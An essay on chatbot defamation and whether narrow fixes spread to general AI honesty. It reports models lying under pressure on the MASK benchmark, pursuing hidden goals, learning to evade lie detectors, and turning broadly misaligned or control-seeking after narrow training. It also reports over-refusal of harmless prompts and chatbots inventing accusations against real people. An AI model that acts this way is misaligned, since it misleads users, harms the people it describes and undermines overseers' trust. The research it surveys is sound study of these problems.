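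Testers could check verbal hedges the way they check percentages, by grouping a chatbot's claims by phrase and counting how many in each group are true. If 90% of unhedged claims, 70% of claims with "probably" and 40% of claims with "possibly" were true, the hedges would help readers decide which claims to check. They would not help if about 70% of the claims in every group were true.

Checking whether a hedge is honest requires a different test, because honesty depends on whether the words match what the model internally represents. A tester could ask about Dr Velling 20 times in slightly different wording. If ten answers mentioned a lawsuit and each stated it as certain, the wording would hide real doubt. If all 20 mentioned it because of the namesake's case, the model would have no doubt to report, but finding the court record through a search and comparing the two dentists' addresses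 could correct the error.

Even a well-calibrated hedge can damage a reputation. Suppose a chatbot says that each of ten dentists was "reportedly accused of malpractice", and three of them really were. A reader who knew that such claims were true 30% of the time would be well informed, but she might still avoid all ten, and the seven who had never been accused would each lose a potential patient. Readers may also miss the doubt, especially if it comes as late as it did in Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France. Courts have so far disagreed about how much warnings help a developer. A hedge attached to one accusation is more specific than a general warning, but it also repeats the accusation.

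A hedge can hurt someone even when the model has no information about her. "There is a 10% chance that Dr Velling has been sued" might only reflect how often dentists are sued, but because it names her, it looks like information about her. A better answer would be "I found no record of a lawsuit against Dr Velling" if the chatbot had searched the court records, or "I have no information about her" if it had not.

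## Experiments on whether a narrow fix spreads to general honesty

A developer that receives a complaint about Dr Velling will probably change only what its chatbot produces about her, or about people accused of misconduct. Patients of other dentists benefit only if the change spreads. An output filter or a name block, such as the one ChatGPT had for Jonathan Turley, can't spread, because neither alters the model.

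Other fixes do alter the model. A developer can edit one stored fact, make the model unlearn a person, train it to refuse certain questions, or train it to write more accurately about people. Researchers have tested how far the effects of each change extend, though mostly on topics other than defamation.

### Editing a single fact

Suppose a model links Dr Velling's name to her namesake's malpractice verdict. An editing method looks for the numbers inside the model that matter most for that link and adjusts them until the model gives a different answer. A real correction should also change some related answers and leave others unchanged. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates this with the musician Prince. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should give that person's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does for a living, but it should still name the same mother.

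*SUIT* (2025) tested three editing methods on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. It scored them with questions like those below, which apply the tests to the Prince example.

| Test | Example question after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Facts about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 26% | 48% | 50% |
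| Subject described indirectly | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subject's other name | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated fact that should not change | Who is Prince's mother? | 22% | 60% | 50% |

All three methods scored zero when the question described the subject indirectly. A chatbot edited this way might stop attributing the verdict to "Nora Velling" but still attribute it to "the dentist on Mill Street".

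The problem has persisted through several generations of methods. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced these tests and found that edits often failed to carry over to related facts. According to a survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that changed the model's weights scored below 50% on about 5,000 edits, while methods that put the new fact in the prompt did better. The survey also found that edits to famous subjects caused more logical errors, so an edit about an obscure dentist might carry over better than one about Prince. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still finds that models do much better on the edited fact than on the facts that follow from it.

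An edit may also hide the old fact instead of removing it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), researchers used a small set of edits to find a few of the model's numbers to switch off. Doing so also brought back the original answers to other edited facts. If a model still represents the verdict as Dr Velling's after an edit, its new answer is accurate but not honest.

### Unlearning a person

Most unlearning experiments teach a model facts about invented authors, make it forget some of those authors, and then ask about them. Asking again in the same words is a weak test, because users won't repeat the wording of a lawyer's letter. *SAUL* (2026) therefore used a model to rewrite every test question with the same meaning, without copying more than three consecutive words.

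After unlearning, some rewordings of a question give the forgotten answer a higher probability than others do. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares nine types of rewording in English across three model families. Questions reworded with a modal verb, such as "could" or "must", gave the correct answer a higher probability than other rewordings in 67.6% of comparisons, and they ranked first in every family. These figures don't measure how often a forgotten fact comes back, but they show that a developer could pass its own test by choosing wordings that give the forgotten answer a low probability.

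What a model says in place of a forgotten answer matters just as much for defamation, since a person whom a chatbot has falsely accused of fraud would gain little if it accused her of arson instead. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives examples from a Llama model with one billion parameters. When asked which languages one author's books had appeared in, models treated with two common unlearning methods still listed Arabic, French and Spanish, close to the original answer. When asked about another author, a model treated with the researchers' own method named a different language, a Taiwanese dialect. They counted this as a success because it broke the link to the original answer.

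*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models forget a fact more easily if they first learned it from several differently worded descriptions. But in all these experiments, the model had been trained on the fact it was made to forget. As far as anyone has shown, no document called Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer, so a developer would have had no text to make ChatGPT unlearn. Unlearning everything about him would have removed the model's knowledge of his home town, and the model could still have made up claims about him.

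### Training a model to refuse

The effects of refusal training do spread, but they spread as refusals to other requests. Developers show a model harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model then also refuses similar requests. In experiments described in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), this training led two models with seven to eight billion parameters to resist more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also rejected over 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. A smaller model's probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10% during training.

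*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces unnecessary refusals to harmless phrases, including ordinary requests for help, that the model learned along with the harmful ones. The model refused less often as the researchers reworded these phrases to look less like the training examples. A chatbot trained to refuse questions such as "Has Dr Velling been sued?" would probably refuse a patient asking how to check a dentist's license more often than someone asking about chemistry.

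*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) chose five words, including "steal" and "shoot", and trained a separate version of a model for each. Every version was trained on the same 256 harmful requests, but only the roughly 51 answers to requests containing its word included an explicit refusal. The other answers gave only the reasons for not helping. The paper then tested each version on 250 harmless requests that used the five words. The same design, with names in place of the words, could show whether training a model to refuse to discuss one dentist named Velling also changes how it discusses other Vellings or other dentists.

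Refusal need not spread this far. For *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers built a "teacher" model that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, then trained other models to copy only part of its safety behavior. Those models did not refuse harmless instructions excessively. A careful developer could keep refusals narrow, but patients asking about other people would still get the same made-up answers.

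### Training for accuracy on biographies

Training a model to write more accurate biographies comes closest to what supporters of liability hope for. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers had three models with about seven billion parameters write ten biographies of each of 7,207 people. They split the texts into single claims, removed those that appeared to be false, and trained each model on the rest. If no claims were left, the training text was an admission that the model didn't know much about the person. One method of removing claims used Wikipedia, and another used a probe, a small program that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

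The probe let through more false claims than the Wikipedia check but worked better. It raised the share of true claims in Mistral's biographies of new people from 29.6% to 76.6%, while the Wikipedia check raised it to 69.5%. The researchers then tested the trained models on medical terms and the plots of films and books, which the biographies had not covered.

| Model and subject | True claims, before and after | Claims per answer, before and after | Answers admitting ignorance, before and after |
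|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | 29.6% → 76.6% | 63 → 11 | 1% → 29% |
| Mistral, plots | 13.6% → 59.7% | 10 → 10 | 0% → 3% |
| Mistral, medical terms | 34.6% → 53.6% | 66 → 24 | 0% → 0% |
| Llama 2, biographies | 31.6% → 65.9% | 78 → 13 | 0% → 12% |
| Llama 2, plots | 47.4% → 53.2% | 21 → 13 | 0% → 1% |
| Llama 2, medical terms | 33.2% → 49.2% | 68 → 28 | 0% → 0% |

Training on biographies also made answers about plots and medical terms more accurate, but it hardly increased admissions of ignorance on those subjects. After this training, 46% of Mistral's claims about medical terms were still false, and it never admitted not knowing a term. Whether admissions carry over may depend on the subjects involved, because Mistral declined to write 44.5% of the biographies after training on plots.

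Much of the gain came from writing less. By a rough calculation, Mistral's wrong claims per medical answer fell from about 43 to 11, while its correct ones fell from about 23 to 13. Training Mistral on biographies with claims removed at random raised its accuracy on new people to 53.4%, about half of the full improvement. The researchers report no such control for models tested on subjects outside their training, so brevity could explain part of the transfer. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) makes the trade-off between accuracy and detail adjustable by training a model on 500 subjects to write more or less cautiously according to a target accuracy in the prompt.

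Earlier studies were less encouraging about transfer. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) reported gains of at least 23% on biographies and 12% on medical questions, from training on each subject. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) reported that training on biographies improved biographies, but nearly all the methods tested did poorly on other kinds of question, including those with false premises and those that need a short answer. The 2025 experiment may have found more transfer because it asked for the same kind of text as in training, a passage about a named thing.

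Training on accurate text can also make a model less accurate. *FLAME* (2024) found this when a model was trained on biographies written with the help of retrieved sources, which were more accurate than its own. A likely reason is that training on facts the model has never encountered teaches it to make claims about unfamiliar people. A developer that responded to complaints by training on correct biographies of obscure people could therefore increase the number of false claims. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) finds that training on a specialist subject made models worse at admitting ignorance, although their internal signals of what they knew stayed intact.

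### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

None of the biography experiments measured honesty directly. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that separates honesty from accuracy. They asked a model a factual question three times in neutral terms, plus two indirect questions if the fact was yes-or-no, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. Then they put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as writing to customers for a company whose product is under investigation for harmful substances. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief, whether or not the belief is correct.

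The 30 models tested in early 2025 lied often. Among ten leading models, lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, and no model shown was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Newer models may lie less, but these correlations are still a reason not to use an accuracy score as a measure of honesty.

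The benchmark's main honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and evasive answers do not count as lies. A model that refused every question would therefore score 100%, a weakness that matters for developers afraid of lawsuits. Anthropic similarly notes that lie detectors can only score what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a great deal without stating anything false. The benchmark also excludes cases where the model has no consistent belief, such as when an honest chatbot would admit that it knows nothing about Dr Velling.

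### When narrow training has wide effects

A small amount of bad training can make a model less honest on subjects the training never covered. This is a form of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained a large Llama model on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers to other questions rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's honesty score on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

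Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained a smaller Llama model on wrong answers in mathematics or medicine. When the model had private information and a reason to misreport it, its honesty score was 34.3 after wrong mathematics and 56.9 after correct mathematics. The corresponding scores for medicine were 38.0 and 55.1. Mixing 1% of bad medical answers into ordinary training data lowered Llama's honesty by 8% and another model's by 25%. But one disinformation test showed the opposite effect after wrong mathematics, and on another benchmark, mixing in 5% to 20% bad answers did not clearly make Llama more deceptive than ordinary training did.

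*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that, in all twelve settings tested, narrow training affected a question less the further the question's representation in the original model lay from the training examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the damage as broad but uneven, and could predict part of it from the model's internal activity before training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites findings that training on insecure code leads to control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on incorrect advice leads to harmful recommendations. It adds that nobody has settled why narrow training spreads at all.

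Good behavior can spread as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested this at OpenAI by replacing 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations about health, in which the model earned rewards for traits such as truthfulness and caution. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and 14 of those gains were statistically significant. One score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. When the researchers rewarded good behavior in many subjects instead of health alone, the model also did better on MASK.

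To test the many-subject version, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. It did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they compared, so the reward made the difference, not the subject. Refusals by the many-subject model rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. On questions that both it and the baseline model answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals can't explain most of the gain.

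Outside OpenAI, *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model trained only to be helpful. Examples of good behavior in some safety categories also improved its behavior in categories the researchers had left out.

The health conversations behind these results covered a narrow subject but rewarded honesty, fairness and open admission of doubt together. A defamation fix would usually reward only the absence of a damaging claim about a person. If the model represents a malpractice verdict as real, rewarding it for reporting a clean record teaches it to contradict itself. The findings of Hu and colleagues suggest that this could reduce honesty elsewhere, although their training data were plainly wrong or harmful, and a few polite omissions might do much less damage.

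### Training honesty directly

Researchers have also trained models to be honest in general, and this has worked better than anything aimed at one falsehood. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, collected five situations in which Claude models lie. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers when a question implied that the user meant harm, but answered the same question correctly when it was worded neutrally. The researchers used no training examples from the five situations. Their best method trained the models to answer honestly when prompts encouraged deception on other subjects, which raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding a well-chosen prompt raised it to 65%.

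The 27% starting point is artificially low. In one situation, the researchers chose questions on which Claude always lied, and in three others they trained the models to lie or conceal something. The increase still shows that honesty can transfer to situations that training never covered, though about a third of the answers remained dishonest.

Honesty learned from admitting mistakes can spread even further than that. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully confirmed or corrected its answer. The researchers also gave the model hidden goals in unrelated tasks, such as booking only one airline's flights. The trained model admitted to these goals even when its instructions told it to keep them secret, while the untrained model consistently denied them. But the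 trained model pursued the goals as successfully as before. A chatbot trained this way might admit, when a patient asked, that it had invented a lawsuit, but it could still invent the lawsuit in its first answer.

Ordinary training data can matter as much as honesty data. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Chinese models that withhold or misstate what they know about certain topics, a real case of narrow suppression. Honesty training helped two Qwen models, but so did training on Alpaca, a common set of general instructions and answers. Scores barely changed when the researchers used a version of Alpaca written by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They suspect that the original data may have worked partly by changing the models' values, so a high score may not come from honesty alone.

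Punishing lies is less reliable than rewarding honesty. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that models trained against a lie detector became either more honest or better at evading the detector. A detector that caught most lies helped make models honest. Courts catch very few of a chatbot's falsehoods, though a lawsuit can affect a model's training only through the developer's choices.

### An experiment that would settle the question

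No published study appears to have trained a model against false claims about real people and then measured its honesty on other subjects. The biography study tested other subjects for accuracy but not honesty, and OpenAI tested them for honesty but after training on health. A researcher could combine the biography study's training with OpenAI's honesty tests.

The experiment would start with several copies of one open model and a list of 2,000 real people: 500 with documented verdicts or convictions, 500 who have faced false public accusations, and 1,000 with clean records. The researcher would run the experiment offline and publish only totals to avoid spreading new falsehoods. Every trained copy would get the same amount of training.

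| Version | What the training rewards | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint fix | Any answer that contains no accusation | A developer that counts only legal claims |
| Refusal | Declining every question about misconduct | A blanket policy |
| Honest about people | True accusations, true denials, and admitting ignorance | A developer that wants truthful answers about people |
| Helpful about people | Answers that a rater finds helpful, on the same questions | Whether the questions alone change the model |
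| Honest about everything | The same rewards as "honest about people", on many subjects | How much honesty training can achieve at best |
| No added training | Nothing | The starting point |

The researcher would first test the model on people in the training set, then on new people, and then on companies, films and chemistry. Before testing, the researcher could measure how far each subject is from the training questions in the model's internal representations, to predict where the effect should fade. For each subject, the researcher would count true claims, false claims, admissions of ignorance, and refusals to answer questions the model could have answered. A MASK-style test would then measure how often the model contradicts the answers it gives to neutral prompts.

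That last measure needs care, because *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) shows that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. In the paper's example, a model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes the sky is blue. A model trained to report a clean record for a dentist may likewise come to represent that record as clean, and it would then be wrong without being dishonest. The researcher should therefore ask about each verdict in several indirect ways before and after training.

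These invented figures for chemistry questions show which results would support each view:

| Version and outcome | Admits ignorance when it doesn't know | Refuses questions it could answer | Contradicts its own belief under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 20% | 2% | 40% |
| Honest about people, honesty spreads | 45% | 3% | 25% |
| Honest about people, no spread | 21% | 2% | 40% |
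| Complaint fix, honesty spreads | 35% | 3% | 32% |
| Complaint fix, dishonesty spreads | 15% | 2% | 50% |

If even the complaint fix made the model more honest about chemistry, lawsuits over single falsehoods could produce general honesty without anyone intending it. If only the version trained to be honest about people improved, the effect of lawsuits on general honesty would depend on what developers chose to reward after a complaint. Existing experiments suggest the second result, with the benefit fading as questions move further from people. Detecting a rise in admissions from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 questions per version and several training runs, because results can vary between runs.

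A university group could afford to run this experiment on small models. The biography study trained its seven-billion-parameter models for only 500 steps on each set of biographies they had written. The experiment should include more than one family of models, because Hu and colleagues found that the same 1% of bad data did three times as much damage to one model as to another. Only a developer could repeat it on a leading commercial model with the kind of large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI used for its health test.

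## Whose errors get corrected

A fix made for one complaint may do little for anyone else, so which errors a developer corrects depends largely on who complains. The people who complain are not always the ones chatbots misdescribe most.

### Accuracy and prominence

Cekinmez and colleagues found that models did worst on recall questions about people with the least-read Wikipedia pages. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when a leading model writes freely. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, they asked three AI models to describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, then checked the claims against Wikipedia. GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 on the best-known subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on the least-known, where 1 means that Wikipedia supported every claim. The researchers left out subjects with very short Wikipedia pages because they couldn't have checked the answers.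 Including them would probably have widened the gap, and most private people have no page at all.

The evidence on biographies is similar. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta, was substantially less accurate about rarely mentioned people than about frequently mentioned ones.

A developer may be able to find doubtful claims without waiting for complaints. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes a program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates how uncertain the model is about each short passage it writes. In the full training data, average uncertainty was 0.48 for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 monthly views and 0.16 for those with more than 100,000. On test biographies, the program identified uncertain passages almost as well for the obscure group (0.937) as for the famous one (0.953), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.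 But the obscure group covered only 64 prompts, and its average uncertainty was close to the famous group's, so the test may have missed the hardest cases. The method would also miss errors the model makes confidently.

Some models do no worse on obscure subjects. In *Beyond Questions*, which covers subjects of all kinds, GPT-5.4's statements were false more often for popular subjects than for obscure ones. Llama 4 Scout was about equally reliable at every level of popularity, with 43% to 46% of its statements true, though it produced only about 9% of the known facts. Models may also make more false statements about a senator than about Dr Velling just because more people ask about the senator. Only developers know how users' questions divide between famous and obscure people.

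### Who notices and who complains

Someone who buys a faulty toaster can see that it doesn't work. Dr Velling isn't the chatbot's customer, so she depends on someone else to tell her about its errors, as members of the public told Brian Hood. Her patients are more likely to book elsewhere than to tell her what they read.

Even among people who could notice a problem, some groups notice and complain less than others. *The Distributive Impacts of Nudnik-based Activism* (Furth-Matzkin, 2021) reviews research on shoppers. In a 1975 survey of 34 American cities, Best and Andreasen found that Black households noticed problems with purchases at a rate of 15.4%, compared with 21.8% for white households, after controlling for income and social status. Poorer and less educated buyers also complained less. Garrett and Toumanoff found a link between complaining and income in more than 24,000 complaints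 to the Better Business Bureau in Wisconsin between 1994 and 2006. Heung and Lam asked 225 hotel customers in Hong Kong how they would react to bad service in a hotel restaurant. Almost 70% of those likely to complain had a university degree, compared with 12% of the others.

Much of this research is old, some of it measures only what people said they would do, and none of it concerns defamation. But Furth-Matzkin's explanations apply to chatbots too. Better-off people tend to know their rights and where to complain, and they expect a result. People who don't expect a result don't complain, so companies have no reason to help them.

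Companies can widen the difference by favoring some complainants over others. Furth-Matzkin describes firms that consider a customer's value to them and online following. A former clerk at a rug store near Chicago told her that he sometimes waived the $100 delivery fee for people who asked. He remembered them as mainly white, although the store had many wealthy customers who were not. AI developers have similar reasons to answer a well-known critic first. According to Robby Starbuck's complaint, a Google employee contacted him on the day he posted about Bard's errors, though he says the false statements continued.

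Persistence also costs money. When Google sent the Munich publishers' lawyers from an email address to an online form, the lawyers filled it in and later went to court. Dr Velling might give up at the form, or be unable to complete it if it asked for a link to a chat that only her patient has.

### Five years of removal requests to Google

Google's records of removal requests show who complains when complaining is free. Since 2014, Europeans have been able to ask search engines to remove links from the results for their own names if the information is inaccurate, irrelevant or out of date. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the 3.2 million links that 502,648 requesters asked Google to remove in the first five years. The researchers worked for Google, and outsiders can't check the data.

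Since 2016, when Google began recording who makes the requests, private individuals have accounted for 84.3% of the links and politicians and officials for 3.5%. Challenges to AI companies may therefore have come from prominent people partly because a chatbot's errors are hard to find and contest. Anyone can search for their own name on Google and see much the same results as their neighbors, but a chatbot may give each of them a different answer.

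Even so, a small group of requesters used the system far more than everyone else and succeeded more often. The 1,000 most active requesters, 0.2% of the total, accounted for 16.3% of the links submitted and 23.4% of those removed. This implies that Google removed about 64% of the links they submitted and about 41% of the rest. Most of the 1,000 were law firms and reputation management agencies, and the most active asked Google to remove 8,222 links, while 35% of all requesters asked about only one.

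That difference doesn't prove favoritism, because a law firm may take only strong cases and knows how to fill in the form. Google rejected 25.8% of requests filed after 2016 because of mistakes by the requester, such as giving the address of Facebook's home page instead of a particular profile. When someone asked Google to remove a Facebook profile, Google recommended Facebook's own privacy settings, which would hide the profile from every search engine but required the person to start again on Facebook.

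A successful request to Google removes a link only from searches for the requester's name, so it rarely helps anyone else. Persistent people can also get true information removed. Google's staff read every request, but Google still removed 150 links after a businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent forged evidence that a court had acquitted him. Google restored the links when reviewers later discovered the forgery. OpenAI says it can't independently investigate disputed facts, so it might find a forgery even harder to catch.

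### Twenty complaints about a thousand errors

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot misdescribes 1,000 people and 20 of them complain. A narrow fix for each complaint helps 20 people. A general improvement that corrects 30% of the errors helps 300 people, but on average only six of those who complained. The other 14 still have a reason to sue, so a developer that mainly wants to avoid lawsuits will prefer the narrow fixes. The developer could do both, which would help 314 people.

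Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people are well known and that they make 15 of the 20 complaints.

| What the developer does | Well-known people helped, of 100 | Little-known people helped, of 900 | Total helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the 20 complaints | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrects 30% of errors about everyone | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Corrects 50% of errors about well-known people and 10% of the rest | 50 | 90 | 140 |

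The narrow fixes help 15% of the well-known people and about 0.6% of the others. The general improvement in the last row works much better for famous people, but it still helps 90 little-known people, 18 times as many as the narrow fixes do.

General measures can even make answers about obscure people worse. *Anchored Decoding* tests a way to reduce copyright risk by keeping a large model's output close to that of a much smaller one. Because the small model contains little information about rare subjects, the method can suppress true facts about them more than true facts about common ones. A developer that used it would reduce its copyright risk, but some of the harm would fall on people like Dr Velling.

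The people who complain may have suffered most, so counting the people helped may understate the value of the narrow fixes. If each complainant suffered w times as much harm as each of the other 980 people, the narrow fixes would prevent 20w units of harm and the 30% improvement would prevent 6w + 294. The narrow fixes would do more good only if w were above 21. That seems unlikely if the people who stay silent include dentists who have lost patients without knowing why. A false accusation probably hurts Dr Velling more than it hurts a professor who can answer it in a national newspaper.

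### People who share a blocked name

A developer could also handle the 20 complaints by blocking the names. If each name belonged to 30 other people, the chatbot would stop discussing 620 people to protect 20. It would never have made a false statement about most of the other 600.

Braslavski and colleagues found that less popular subjects were more likely to share a name with another subject. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and 3,293 of the river names in their data were not unique. Models are therefore more likely to confuse private people with someone else, and a block meant for someone else is more likely to affect them.

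David Mayer, a drama professor in Manchester, had already been harmed by this kind of confusion. Turley recounts that a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used Mayer's name, and that the professor, who had done nothing wrong, faced restrictions on travel and communication as a result. After he died, ChatGPT would not give his name. OpenAI blamed a tool that had flagged the name by mistake, and nothing published shows that the rebel's use of the name was the reason.

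Blocking a name can also disrupt people's own use of the chatbot. The blocks probably covered users' messages as well as the chatbot's answers, so a job applicant called David Faber might have seen the chat end when he pasted in his résumé. If OpenAI blocked Dr Velling's name, a patient who pasted in a list of local dentists and asked which were open on Saturdays could get an error message instead of an answer.

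Blocking a person's name removes true information about them as well as false. Turley has written a book on free speech, and a ChatGPT answer that recommended it and named its author would have stopped at his name. He asks whether people should have a "right to be known" to match the right to be forgotten, and notes that American law has no established precedent for one. Someone who objects to a block is therefore in a weaker position than someone who objects to a falsehood. Turley expects companies to have little motive to lift these blocks unless they face some liability for them.

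### When a few complaints help everyone

Complaints by a few people can protect many others. In *Consumer Activism*, Arbel and Shapira (2019) defend "nudniks", customers who post angry reviews, demand to see the manager or sue over small sums when most people would let the matter drop. A company that can't tell in advance which customers will do this has to treat everyone well, because it is too late to make an offer once the angry review appears.

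In 2017, United Airlines removed a passenger from a flight to make room for someone else. United's contract allowed the removal, but the publicity was terrible. The rate at which airlines bumped passengers then fell from 0.62 to 0.44 per 10,000, the lowest in decades, which helped travelers who had never complained. *Theory of the Nudnik* (Arbel and Shapira, 2020) warns that companies increasingly use customer data to identify likely complainers and placate them, or avoid selling to them, before they can draw attention to a problem.

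If the law penalizes AI developers only for repeating a falsehood after notice, they don't need to predict who will complain, because the notice contains the name to block. If they must also pay for the first false statement, they could still guess that famous people and large companies are more likely to sue, and take extra care only with them.

Whether a correction helps other people also depends on the cause of the error. If Google responded to the Munich case by checking every overview against its sources, one publisher's complaint would protect every company that appears in an overview. By contrast, a developer who corrects a single wrong birthday learns little about how to get other birthdays right.

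Furth-Matzkin points out that even when complaints lead to a general change, the change may suit the people who complained better than everyone else. Starbuck's settlement with Meta made him an adviser on bias in its AI, which would do little for a dentist whom the model confuses with someone with the same name. Arbel and Shapira had already argued in their 2019 essay that persistent complainers come from many backgrounds, and that a privileged complainer still does good if the whole market improves. They accept that some research finds persistent complainers more educated and affluent on average, and they call for more evidence.

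Complaints can also help everyone if a developer uses them to test new models, as OpenAI did when it reran conversations in which users had reported errors. But a test built from reported errors will contain few that nobody noticed. Ordinary question sets had a similar gap because they mostly covered popular subjects. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) addressed it by turning facts drawn at random from a large database into questions about both famous and obscure subjects.

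A developer could do the same with people by picking 1,000 dentists at random from public registers, asking the chatbot whether each had faced discipline, and comparing the answers with the records. The sample would include people like Dr Velling, who would not have to discover the error or write a letter. But the legal risk of knowing about false accusations could deter a developer from running the test.

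## Liability rules compared by the conduct they reward

A developer is more likely to test what its chatbot says about 1,000 dentists if nobody can use the results against it in court. Liability rules affect many choices like this one. A simple way to compare the rules is to find the cheapest way a developer can comply with each.

A German case shows that that response may do little for honesty. A beauty clinic in Recklinghausen had a website chatbot that answered questions and booked appointments. In April 2025 someone asked it whether the clinic's directors, two doctors known in the media as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, and in further answers gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW complained, then sued, and has published the judgment.

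After the complaint, the clinic told the chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that removed the word from the chatbot's answers. This stopped the false claims, but the chatbot could no longer tell patients about the doctors advertised on the clinic's website who really were specialists. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled against the clinic in May 2026, noting that a claimant does not have to show an offender how to comply.

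### Liability for every error

Under strict liability, even a careful developer pays for every false and damaging statement its model makes. English libel law comes closest to this rule. Binns and Edwards note that it requires no intention, although some defences depend on the publisher's state of mind. But an English judge held in 2009 that Google was not the publisher of search extracts that linked a company's services with words such as "scam". One of his reasons was that Google could not press a button to stop the words from ever reappearing.

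The cheapest response depends on the size of the award. In the earlier cost comparison, 200 people complained a year, blocking a name cost $5,000, and a better model cost $20 million and cut complaints by 80%. If each complainant also wins damages, paying them and blocking the names is cheapest for awards below $120,000. The better model is cheapest for awards between $120,000 and $495,000. Above that, it is cheapest for the developer to stop answering questions about people, which means users also lose the true answers.

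Henderson and colleagues oppose strict liability because no technical fix removes every error, so the rule could shut down a promising industry. A legislature could address this objection by making awards smaller and easier to claim. If 1,000 people claimed each year, the better model would be cheapest at any award between $20,000 and $95,000. Dr Velling would not have to prove carelessness, so she would not need an expert witness, but she would still have to find out what the chatbot had told her patients.

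The European duty to keep personal data accurate covers even errors that do little harm to a person's reputation. A website quoted Binns saying something he didn't recall saying and called him a professor at Cambridge, although he teaches at Oxford. He and Edwards suspect that a language model wrote the quotation. They think the rights to correction and erasure may protect people better than libel law, which focuses on damages and does less to prevent repetition.

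The easiest response to a request under this duty is to block everything about the person, as OpenAI offered to do over the wrong birthday. If Dr Velling asked for a correction and got a block, her patients might be unable to learn where she practises. Developers object that they can't reliably correct a single fact inside a model, but a regulator could accept a correction made outside it, such as checking answers against a current source. The regulator could also refuse to treat a block as a correction, because European law gives people separate rights to correction and blocking. The duty would not help companies that a model describes falsely, since LG München I held that the data-protection regulation did not apply to the publishers who sued Google.

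### Rules that depend on what the developer knows

If liability begins only after notice, as in the German autocomplete ruling, the developer owes Dr Velling nothing until her lawyer writes. The developer can then block her name or filter out the malpractice claim without fixing the same confusion about other dentists.

Henderson and colleagues would include a notice procedure among a developer's duties when an error persists. They warn that people have abused similar procedures for copyright, and that some have invented lawsuits and judgments to get true information removed. A dentist who really lost a malpractice case could likewise try to get that fact removed. The developer could ask for evidence, such as a court record showing that the dentist who lost practised in another state. A stricter version could also require the developer to look for the cause of the error and check whether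 it affects other people.

American public figures suing for defamation must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The easiest response for a developer is to avoid learning about particular falsehoods and to fix those it receives letters about. The rule suppresses little true speech, and its defenders can argue that developers liable for every honest mistake about senators would stop discussing them. Henderson and colleagues reply that this protection suits people better than software, which has no state of mind.

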